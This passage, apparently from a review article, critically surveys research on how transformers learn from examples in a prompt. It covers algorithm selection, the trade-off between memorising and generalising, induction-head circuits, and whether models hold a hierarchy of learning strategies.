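In *Why In-Context Learning Models Are Good Few-Shot Learners?*, Wu, Wang and Yao (2025) dispute the idea that these networks select from a list of algorithms. They claim that a transformer instead learns a "data-dependent optimal" algorithm, meaning whatever procedure works best on tasks like those it was trained on, even if that procedure has no name.

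The experiments used three families of classification problems, each with a known best method. The first method compares a new item with every example and gives more weight to the labels of similar ones. The second averages the examples in each class and picks the class whose average is closest to the new item. The third condenses all the examples into one summary and uses it with the new item to make a prediction.

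A transformer trained on a single family performed about as well as that family's best method and drew the same boundaries between the classes. When Wu and colleagues trained one transformer on all three families, it performed nearly as well on each as that family's best method, which none of the three methods could do when trained on the mixture. So far, the results are what we would expect from a network that selects among the three methods.

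Wu and colleagues then gave this transformer a kind of problem that was not in its training data. Items within a certain distance of the centre belonged to one class and items further out belonged to the other, and the distance varied between problems. Class averages don't help here, because both classes surround the centre. According to Wu and colleagues, none of the three methods does better than guessing, so a network that only selected among them would not improve with more examples. The transformer's accuracy did improve, but it stayed below the best possible.

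This is good evidence that the network wasn't limited to choosing among exactly those three methods. It is weaker evidence that the network had found a procedure suited to the new problems, because the experiment doesn't rule out a more general rule. For instance, a rule that copies the label of the closest example would also improve on the new problems, at least slowly.

Another test kept the three familiar families but drew the items from a different distribution. The network's accuracy fell as this distribution moved further from the training distribution. Wu and colleagues argue that a true selector would not be so sensitive, since each of its algorithms would work for any distribution of inputs. *The Illusion of Replacement* (2026) cites similar evidence from linear regression, where transformers trained on least-squares problems failed when the kind of prompt changed.

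The argument works against a network that runs exact algorithms, but a trained network could at best run approximate ones. The network that Bai and colleagues construct selects algorithms by design, yet it has a guarantee only for data within certain limits, because a fixed number of layers allows only a fixed number of steps. Its accuracy could also fall outside those limits, so sensitivity to unfamiliar inputs doesn't settle whether a network selects algorithms. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) calls it an open question how a network picks the correct rule from the context.

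### How training favours one strategy over another

Wurgaft and colleagues ask why training leaves a network with one strategy rather than another. They trained transformers in three settings, each with sequences from a limited set of tasks. The network could either memorise those tasks or learn a strategy that also works for new ones.

| Setting | Memorising strategy | Generalising strategy |
|---|---|---|
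| Balls and urns | Average over the training urns, weighted by how well they fit the draws | Count the colours drawn, with a small allowance for unseen ones |
| Linear regression | Average over the training rules, weighted by how well they fit the examples | Ridge regression |
| Classification | Use labels learned for particular items in training | Use the label of the matching item in the prompt |

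Networks memorised their training tasks when there were few of them and generalised when there were many. With an intermediate number, a network often generalised first and memorised later. This order may seem surprising, because memorising nearly always gives a lower loss on the training tasks.

The explanation that Wurgaft and colleagues propose is a trade-off between fit and complexity. In their formula, the network's prediction is a weighted average of the two strategies' predictions. The weights come from the odds in favour of memorising:

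log odds = γ · s^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔC

Here s is the number of training steps, ΔL is how much lower memorising's average loss is on the training tasks, and ΔC is how much more complex memorising is. To estimate complexity, they compressed the code and data each strategy needs and took the size of the smallest file. The memorising strategy has to store every task, so ΔC grows with the number of tasks. The constants α and γ, and a third inside ΔC, control how quickly evidence builds up and how heavily complexity counts.

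Some invented numbers show how the formula works. Let γ be 1, α be 0.5, ΔL be 0.1 and ΔC be 10.

| Training steps | Log odds of memorising | Weight on memorising |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 10,000 | 0 | 50% |
| 22,500 | +5 | 99.3% |

Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises. Later, the better fit outweighs the complexity term. If more tasks doubled ΔC to 20, the crossover would come at 40,000 steps instead of 10,000. More tasks can also shrink ΔL by making the two strategies' predictions more similar, which delays the crossover further. With enough tasks, a network might never reach the crossover.

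Wurgaft and colleagues fitted only the three constants, across checkpoints from 11 training runs, and repeated the fit for networks and tasks of different sizes. The formula accounted for 97% of the variation in the networks' predictions in linear regression. Its agreement with the networks averaged 0.92 in classification, and the rank correlation between its predictions and theirs averaged 0.97 in the urn task. Larger networks memorised more, and the formula captured this with a smaller fitted penalty on complexity.

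This is an impressive fit for so few constants, but it covers settings where two strategies explain nearly everything a network does. It also describes selection during training, since the prompt doesn't change the weights on the two strategies.

In the earlier example of two training urns and ten red draws in a row, if a network gives the two strategies equal weight at the end of training, the formula predicts a 76% chance of another red. This is halfway between the memorising strategy's 60% and the generalising strategy's 92%. But ten reds in a row are about 30 times more likely if the urn could hold any proportion of red than if it must be one of the two training urns. A learner that also weighed the strategies by this evidence would rely almost entirely on the generalising one and predict about 91%.

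The published fit does not show which of these a trained network would do. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted their formula on sequences from the training tasks, where such a surprising run would rarely occur, and they describe extending it to new tasks as an important next step. Their account therefore explains where strategies come from, but not whether a network can switch between them within a prompt. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) also attributes the choice to training, proving for a simplified transformer that a property of the training data can determine whether the network uses a shortcut based on position.

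### From straight lines to curves in one prompt

In *When Context Sticks*, Rød, Streit and colleagues switched between two kinds of function within a single prompt. They trained 12-layer transformers on linear and quadratic functions of two inputs. The linear functions multiply each input by a coefficient and add the results, and the quadratic ones do the same with the squares of the inputs. The examples had no noise, so two quadratic examples are normally enough to work out both coefficients.

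Each training sequence contained a single function. At test time, the network was given up to 20 examples of a linear function, then up to 20 of a quadratic one, and had to predict the next quadratic output. The researchers ran 1,000 batches for each combination of lengths they tested.

Without any linear examples, the error was almost zero once the prompt had more than two quadratic ones. The error rose with the number of linear examples. When few quadratic examples followed, the first few linear ones caused most of the increase. Adding quadratic examples lowered the error again, but each helped less than the one before.

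How fast the networks recovered depended on the order of their training.

| Training order | Recovery on quadratic functions |
|---|---|
| Linear in the first half, quadratic in the second | Fastest |
| Linear in the first half, both in the second | Slower |
| Both throughout, chosen at random | Slowest, with little improvement after many linear examples |

The network that recovered fastest had trained only on quadratic functions for the second half of its training. It did noticeably worse when the order in the prompt was reversed and it had to recover on linear functions. Rød and colleagues suggest that it had partly forgotten how to handle them. Its quick recovery on quadratic functions is therefore doubtful evidence of flexibility, since it may have had a weaker linear strategy to abandon.

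The interference could come from a network holding on to its linear algorithm for too long, but a learner with only one algorithm could produce much the same pattern. Such a learner might fit a single quadratic function to every example in the prompt. Linear outputs are unrelated to the squares of the inputs, so the linear examples would act as noise and pull the fitted coefficients towards zero. With ten linear and ten quadratic examples, the coefficients would be about half their true size. Ignoring chance variation in small samples, the error would then be about 25% of the error from always predicting zero. It would be about 44% with five quadratic examples and 11% with 20, so this learner's error also falls by less with each added quadratic example.

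Pooling might also explain why, oddly, a few linear examples reduced the error of the network with the fastest recovery when the prompt held very few quadratic ones. Rød and colleagues think the linear examples biased the network toward smaller quadratic coefficients, as pooling would. They leave comparing the networks with standard regression formulas to future work, so it remains unclear whether the errors come from the wrong algorithm or the wrong data.

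The prompts were also unlike anything in training. No single linear or quadratic function fits both halves, so a Bayesian learner that assumed one function per prompt would have no consistent hypothesis. The experiment shows how networks behave when an assumption from training fails. Networks whose training included a change of rule, such as those of Dudley and colleagues, handled the change far better.

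### Subtasks that change the computation

Earlier tasks can also supply parts of a later one. In *Distinct Computations Emerge From Compositional Curricula in In-Context Learning*, Lee, Lampinen and colleagues trained eight-layer transformers on prompts that each have two hidden numbers, a and b. One subtask is to find the remainder when aˣ is divided by 59, and the other is to do the same for bˣ. The combined task is to raise b to the power aˣ and find the remainder when the result is divided by 59.

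A smaller case shows why this is hard. Let a be 3, b be 5 and the divisor be 7. For x = 2, the first subtask gives the remainder of 3² = 9, which is 2. Using this as the exponent of 5 gives 25, which has a remainder of 4, but the correct answer is the remainder of 5⁹, which is 6. The network therefore can't feed the answer from one subtask into the other. It has to work out a and b, or something equivalent, and combine them differently.

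One network trained on prompts with ten examples of each subtask followed by four of the combined task. A comparison network trained on the same kinds of examples, but each of its prompts contained only one task. On pairs of a and b absent from training, the first network made fewer errors on the combined task, even though the comparison network's prompt had included at least 20 combined examples by the same point.

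To look for the method inside the networks, Lee and colleagues trained simple classifiers to read intermediate values from the internal states. While the first network worked on the combined task, the classifiers could recover b and the exponent it needed, most clearly in the fifth and sixth of its eight layers. They did much worse on the comparison network. The subtasks thus seem to have changed how the network computes its answers as well as making them more accurate.

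A mismatch test supports this, using one pair of hidden numbers in the subtask examples and another in the combined examples. The network trained with four combined examples per prompt failed, and did not improve as it saw more combined examples. It evidently kept relying on the subtasks even when the evidence in the prompt showed that they no longer applied.

Other networks trained on prompts with different proportions of subtask and combined-task examples, and their strategies changed gradually. With four examples of each subtask and 16 of the combined task, a network could still improve slightly in the mismatch test. In ordinary prompts, the classifiers could decode the intermediate values well at the network's first combined problem but much less well afterwards. The network may have combined the subtasks when it had no combined examples, then moved towards learning directly from combined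 examples once it had some.

This result is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a change of algorithm within a prompt. The evidence from the classifiers is correlational, as Lee and colleagues acknowledge, because a value can be readable without the network using it. The combined task also always began at the same place in that network's training prompts, so the change could depend on position instead of on how much the network had learned. Moving the start of the combined task would help test whether position explains the change, and altering the intermediate values inside the network would help test whether its answers depend on them.

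## Whether there is a hierarchy of learning strategies inside the model

Evidence that a model holds separate levels of learning strategy has to come from the network's internal states, which are the numbers it computes as it reads. Better scores on later tasks can't establish the claim, because it is about what goes on inside the model.

### What an internal hierarchy would require

A model with a hierarchy of learning strategies would need an internal state that represents what the tasks in the prompt have in common. Suppose a model has read about twenty farms with average egg weights close to 60 grams. A state that represents the typical average and the spread between farms should be much the same after a different list of twenty farms with the same average and spread, whereas a state that only stores the egg weights from the prompt would differ.

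Altering this state would also have to change how the model learns a new task. In the egg example, the learning rate on the first egg was 0.2 after similar farms and 0.8 when the learner expected farms to differ widely. Researchers could copy the state from a run with widely differing farms into a run with similar ones, just before the first egg from a new farm. The first guess should stay at 60 grams, but a 70-gram egg should now move the estimate to 68 grams instead of 62. Training a classifier to read the spread between farms from the state wouldn't be enough.

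Finally, the effect would have to carry over to tasks that look different. If the altered state changes only how the model reacts to egg weights, it may only be knowledge about eggs. A general strategy, such as reacting cautiously when single observations are unreliable, should also affect a task about delivery times or one told as a story. But a good learner shouldn't carry everything over, since noisy egg weights are little reason to distrust a railway timetable.

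### Reading a prompt as a change of weights

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) prove in *Learning without training* that a prompt has exactly the same effect on a transformer's output as a certain change to its weights. This result seems to imply that every transformer contains a learning procedure.

A transformer layer has two main parts. Attention combines the current token with information from earlier ones, and a feed-forward network then processes the result, starting by multiplying it by a table of weights. Suppose the attention output and the table of weights are each a single number. Attention outputs 2 without the prompt and 4 with it. If the weight is 3, the product is 6 without the prompt and 12 with it. Deleting the prompt and changing the weight to 6 would also give 12, so the prompt is equivalent to adding 3 to the weight.

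For a real layer, the equivalent change is

ΔW = W · (A(C, x) − A(x)) · A(x)ᵀ / ‖A(x)‖²

where W is the table of weights, x is the current token and C is the prompt before it. A(C, x) is what attention passes on with the prompt, and A(x) is what it passes on without it. The raised T turns a column of numbers into a row, and the double bars give a length. With the numbers above, the formula gives 3 × (4 − 2) × 2 / 2² = 3.

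This is the smallest change that works, and mathematicians call it a rank-one change because it responds to only one direction of input. Most real transformers also need a matching adjustment to some constant terms. Dherin and colleagues checked the result in a ten-layer transformer they had trained on linear regression, and the two calculations differed by about a millionth.

The equivalence is a matter of algebra, so it can't show which learning rule a model follows, or even that it learns anything. It holds for any prompt, including one with no task in it, and for an untrained network with random weights. It also holds for networks that use a recurrent layer instead of attention, although these usually learn less well from context. The network's weights don't change, and the altered weights describe a different computation that would have given the same answer.

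Dherin and colleagues also describe the changes from successive tokens as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that this form is algebraic too. Once we know how a weight changed, we can always find a loss that makes the change a gradient step. In the one-number example, the weight w moves from 3 to 6, which is a gradient descent step of size 1 on the loss −3w. If the weight had moved to 1 instead, the loss 2w would have explained the move.

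The experiments are more informative than the identity. Dherin and colleagues took a trained transformer and compared the implied weight changes with those produced by training its feed-forward weights on the same examples. The two reduced the error in similar ways and pointed in similar directions, which suggests that the trained network was doing something like fitting the examples. But they tested only small transformers trained on linear regression, where any sensible method would reduce the same error. They also show that a simplified network with specially chosen weights can perform exactly one step of gradient descent on the squared error, but this doesn't establish that language models do the same.

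The theorem also covers removing only part of the prompt. One could delete the earlier farms, keep the eggs from the present one, and get the same output by altering the weights. The formula for this alteration uses the present farm's eggs and the current token as well as the earlier farms, so the alteration is different after every new egg. It therefore doesn't isolate what the model has learned about farms in general, and can't be treated as a stored belief about them.

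Another experiment by Dherin and colleagues comes closer to a test of hierarchy. They fitted a single fixed change to the weights of a one-layer transformer, using up to 100 different queries after the same prompt. With enough queries, this change also approximated the prompt's effect on new queries. The new queries belonged to the same task, so the experiment does not show whether a fixed change fitted to several earlier tasks would alter how the network learns another. One could test this by applying such a change before a new task and measuring how far the first observation moves the prediction.

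### Patterns within patterns

Most of the evidence on how language models pick up patterns from a prompt concerns copying. An induction head is an attention head that finds earlier occurrences of the current token and attends to the tokens that followed them. If "b" followed "a" before, the head helps the model predict "b" after the next "a". *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) studies what happens when this rule isn't enough.

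Suppose a sequence contains two chunks, "a b c d" and "d b a c", in random order. The letter after "b" is "c" in one chunk and "a" in the other, so a model needs the letter before "b" to predict it. Saanum and colleagues call this a second-order sequence. In a third-order sequence, the chunks appear in a few fixed orders, which form larger chunks. The model can then also predict which small chunk comes next, if it looks back far enough.

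The main second-order sequences had four chunks of eight tokens, each repeated eight times, making 256 tokens in total. The third-order sequences had 512. The tokens were picked at random from the model's vocabulary, so the sequences didn't resemble ordinary text. Three Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 3 billion weights, all learned to predict both kinds.

Saanum and colleagues found that some induction heads in later layers learned to attend to the right successor as the sequence went on. Others, in earlier layers, attended to all the past successors regardless of the chunk. When they set the output of every induction head to zero, the two smaller models fell to chance, while the largest stayed above chance but did much worse. Zeroing the same number of randomly chosen other heads had little effect.

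They then trained a classifier on each head's output to predict whether the current chunk was the same type as the previous one, to find where the information about chunks came from. For small chunks, the classifiers for several heads were more than 90% accurate. For larger chunks, the classifiers were less accurate, and the heads that carried this information were in later layers. Zeroing the heads whose classifiers were most accurate sharply reduced the models' accuracy, again by much more than zeroing random heads.

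The most precise test switched off one head that makes each token attend to the one before it, in the model with 1.5 billion weights. An induction head in the next layer still attended mostly to tokens that had followed earlier copies of the current token, but it almost completely lost the ability to select the ones from the right kind of chunk.

Zeroing these heads changed the models' predictions, which is good evidence that the predictions depend on them. But it doesn't show that the heads' output carries information to later layers about which chunk the model is processing. A more specific test would replace a head's output with what the same head produces in a different chunk, and check whether the prediction switches to match.

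A more basic limitation is that the hierarchy here is in the sequence, and a model can predict hierarchical patterns without learning hierarchically. It could predict much of the sequence with the single rule of finding an earlier stretch that matches the recent past and copying what came next. Third-order sequences need a longer match than second-order ones, but the rule is the same, so the way the model learns from a new sequence may not have changed.

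Each sequence also used one small set of tokens throughout, so it counts as one task. To test hierarchical learning, researchers could put several sequences in one prompt, each with new tokens. The model would still have to see a chunk before it could reproduce it, but if it had learned from the earlier sequences that chunks are eight tokens long and recur in fixed orders, it might need fewer repetitions to predict the later sequences well. Researchers could then zero or replace the relevant heads and check whether this advantage disappears.

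The circuit seems to be common and to matter outside artificial sequences. Saanum and colleagues ran some of the same tests on four models from other families or generations, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2. They also gave Qwen a text that mentions San Antonio and San Francisco and then returns to the Alamo, which is in San Antonio. At the next "San", one of the adaptive heads attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco". They leave open whether the circuit could support learning abstract relationships from a few examples, as some visual puzzles require. A transferable learning strategy would probably need something like this ability.

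### Selecting, learning or composing tasks

The simplest alternative to a hierarchy of learning strategies is that a language model mostly recognises tasks from its training, as Xie and colleagues suggest. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023) support this view in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, concluding from a theoretical analysis that, in their setting, in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning it.

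In *What Do Language Models Learn in Context?*, Li, Hou and colleagues (2024) tested this idea against two others. One is that training gives a model a general learning algorithm, which it runs on the examples in the prompt. The other, which they favour and call the structured task hypothesis, is that the model uses the examples to combine tasks it already knows into a sequence.

The experiments used Llama 2 models and three sets of short texts, two of reviews and one of news stories. The first test replaced the usual answers, such as "positive" and "negative", with arbitrary words, a task very unlikely to have appeared in training. The largest model scored near chance with few examples, but its score rose above 80% as examples were added. On two of the three datasets, it eventually did as well as with the usual answers. So the model wasn't limited to selecting whole tasks it had seen before.

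In the second test, Li, Hou and colleagues kept the answers unchanged and transformed the texts, along with layout words such as "Review" and "Sentiment". The largest model scored near or below chance no matter how many examples it received. They argue that this is evidence against a learned algorithm, because an algorithm that learns from the examples should handle both alterations. Logistic regression scored about 50% on the altered texts, compared with 41% for random guessing.

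Nine points above guessing is a weak result, so the altered task was hard even for a method designed to learn from examples. The argument also depends on a learned algorithm treating words as meaningless symbols. An algorithm that relies on what words mean would handle strange answers, because the reviews would still make sense, but it would fail on strange texts. The test is therefore good evidence against an algorithm with no prior expectations about language, but not against one with strong expectations.

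In another test, Li, Hou and colleagues checked whether the largest model was running linear regression trained by gradient descent. They gave it 32 examples that paired familiar labels with randomly chosen words, then asked for the partner of a label it had already seen. Linear regression solved nearly all of these problems. The model scored about 93% on the datasets with few labels but only 59.8% on one with many more, and it did poorly on different problems than linear regression did, so it was probably not running that algorithm.

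The evidence for composition is more tentative. If the model first classifies a review and then translates the label into its new word, it should do better on the full task when the translation is easier. Li, Hou and colleagues found correlations of 0.34 to 0.42 between scores on the translation and scores on the full task. Familiar translations were also easier. On the dataset with many labels, the score rose from 59.8% for random words to 84.5% for antonyms and 95.8% for synonyms.

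These results fit composition, but they also fit a model that finds unexpected pairings harder to learn. If "positive" is paired with an arbitrary word, the model has to learn that pairing from the prompt, whatever it already knew. Li, Hou and colleagues suggest that a pairing that looks arbitrary can still be a chain of familiar steps, such as a synonym of a synonym. Even if they are right, this would show a hierarchy of tasks, with simple ones inside complex ones, but not that the model has several ways of learning.

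### Nine tasks with little help from language

A general learning strategy should work on problems where a model's knowledge of language helps little. De Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, tested this with GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-3.5 MoE. The nine tasks used strings of symbols, mazes, graphs and simulated vending machines. In one, the model had to decide whether a string of ones and zeros had an even number of zeros. Prompts contained up to 100 examples, and each model made 1.89 million predictions.

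The table gives the average accuracy across models with the best type of prompt for each task. For reversal and stack operations, the average leaves out some models that ran out of tokens. The last column gives the best result from three conventional methods (decision trees, nearest neighbours and a small neural network).

| Task | Language models | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|
| Find a fixed pattern in a string | 94% | 87% |
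| Check a vending machine's balance | 81% | 84% |
| Decide whether the number of zeros is even | 80% | 95% |
| Check the result of stack operations | 73% | 72% |
| Check whether one string reverses another | 61% | 72% |
| Check a path through a maze | 63% | not tested |
| Calculate a vending machine's balance | 16% | not tested |

Accuracy generally rose with more examples, and the best averages usually came with 50 or 100. With that many, the rest of the prompt mattered much less. When de Wynter replaced the instructions with random words, the models started badly but came close to their normal accuracy as the number of examples grew. They evidently got most of what they needed from the examples.

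But their accuracy fell as the test items became less like the examples, most steeply when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy also varied widely between similar tasks. A simple machine with a fixed number of internal states can both find a pattern and check a maze path, yet the models' average accuracy on these two tasks differed by 31 points. De Wynter concludes that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, but not a robust form of it.

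This is evidence against the idea that these models had one general strategy that works equally well on all problems of a formal type. It is weaker evidence about learning strategies, because a model can work out the rule and still fail to apply it. For example, following a long path through a maze takes many steps, and most of the prompts left no room to write them out. De Wynter excluded models trained to reason at length, and expects them to do better but to remain inconsistent across tasks.

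The comparison with conventional methods is also uneven, since those methods had 2,000 training examples and the language models had at most 100. Each prompt contained only one task, so the study shows how well four older models learned single tasks, but it can't show whether earlier tasks would have changed how they learned.

### Learning that shape matters

Children are the best-known example of learning at two levels. A child who hears "ball" and "block" learns that balls are round and blocks are square, and also that objects with the same name tend to have the same shape. Psychologists call the second kind of knowledge an overhypothesis, a generalisation about generalisations. It lets the child learn a new word from a single example.

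Hierarchical Bayesian inference explains why one example can be enough. In a model by Charles Kemp and colleagues, a number α describes how much shapes vary within a category, and the learner infers it from many categories. If there are ten equally common shapes, the chance that a second object has the same shape as the first is

(1 + α/10) / (1 + α)

The chance is more than 99% when α is 0.005 and about 61% when α is 0.78. Earlier categories therefore determine how much the learner infers from the first example of a new category, even though they don't help it predict that example's shape.

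Cacioli (2026), in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction*, tested whether small transformers learn this kind of rule. He trained them from scratch on invented sentences such as "A blicket is a mundi zeppo frell thing", where "mundi", "zeppo" and "frell" stand for a shape, a colour and a texture. In the main condition, every object with the same name had the same shape, while colour and texture varied. The networks had 3.4 to 25.6 million weights, and he did 120 main training runs across eight versions of the data.

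The networks in the main condition chose between two shapes for each noun, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 100% of the time for nouns from training and 51% to 52% of the time for new nouns. Cacioli concludes that the networks retrieved examples but did not learn the general rule.

The main test doesn't support that conclusion, because it gave no example of the new noun. A child who knows that names go with shapes still can't tell what shape a "zull" is before seeing one. An ideal learner would also score 50%, so a score at chance doesn't show whether a network has learned the rule.

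In a smaller but more relevant follow-up test, Cacioli put one sentence describing a zull before the question, and the correct shape's average rank in the network's ranking improved from 5.65 to 4.28. But when the question was about a different new noun, the rank of the shape from the sentence improved almost as much, to 4.33. The example made its shape more likely for any noun, which is not what the general rule implies.

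Even this failure may have occurred because the networks could barely tell the new nouns apart. A transformer represents each token by a list of numbers that it adjusts in training, and the new nouns had never appeared in training. The networks' internal states for different new nouns were almost identical, so they could hardly have connected a shape with one new noun and not another. When Cacioli replaced the new nouns' numbers with those of trained nouns, the states became as distinct as those for trained nouns. A better test would give new meanings to familiar tokens, which the network could tell apart.

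The networks could also do well in training without learning the rule in a form they could apply to new words. The sentences followed a few fixed patterns, so it was enough to learn which kind of word belonged in each position. In the main condition, shape was the consistent feature throughout training, so there was nothing about the general rule to infer from a particular prompt. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues trained their transformers on sequences that each had a different prior. Cacioli's study is evidence that predicting text does not automatically produce knowledge about categories in general, but it is too narrow to show that large language models lack such knowledge.

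### Levels built into an architecture

Engineers can also build levels of learning into a network. *Nested Learning* (2025) proposes such an architecture, with a module that modifies itself, and discusses higher-order in-context learning. Built-in levels are different from levels that emerge in an ordinary model, and having them doesn't show that a model learns its fifth task in a new way because of the first four.

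Better predictions wouldn't show that a model has a hierarchy of learning strategies, because an extra level could help just by storing facts for longer. A network with built-in levels would be easier to test than an ordinary language model if researchers could reset one level without changing the others. They could let it work through several tasks, then reset only the upper levels before a new task. If the reset changed how fast the network learned from the new data but not its first guess, those levels would have held something about how to learn. Repeating the test with the earlier tasks in numbers and the new one in words would show how general that information was.

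A positive result would still apply only to networks with these levels built in. An ordinary transformer has no separate level to reset while it reads a prompt. If it has anything comparable, training must have produced it, and researchers would first have to find it among the states the network uses for everything else.
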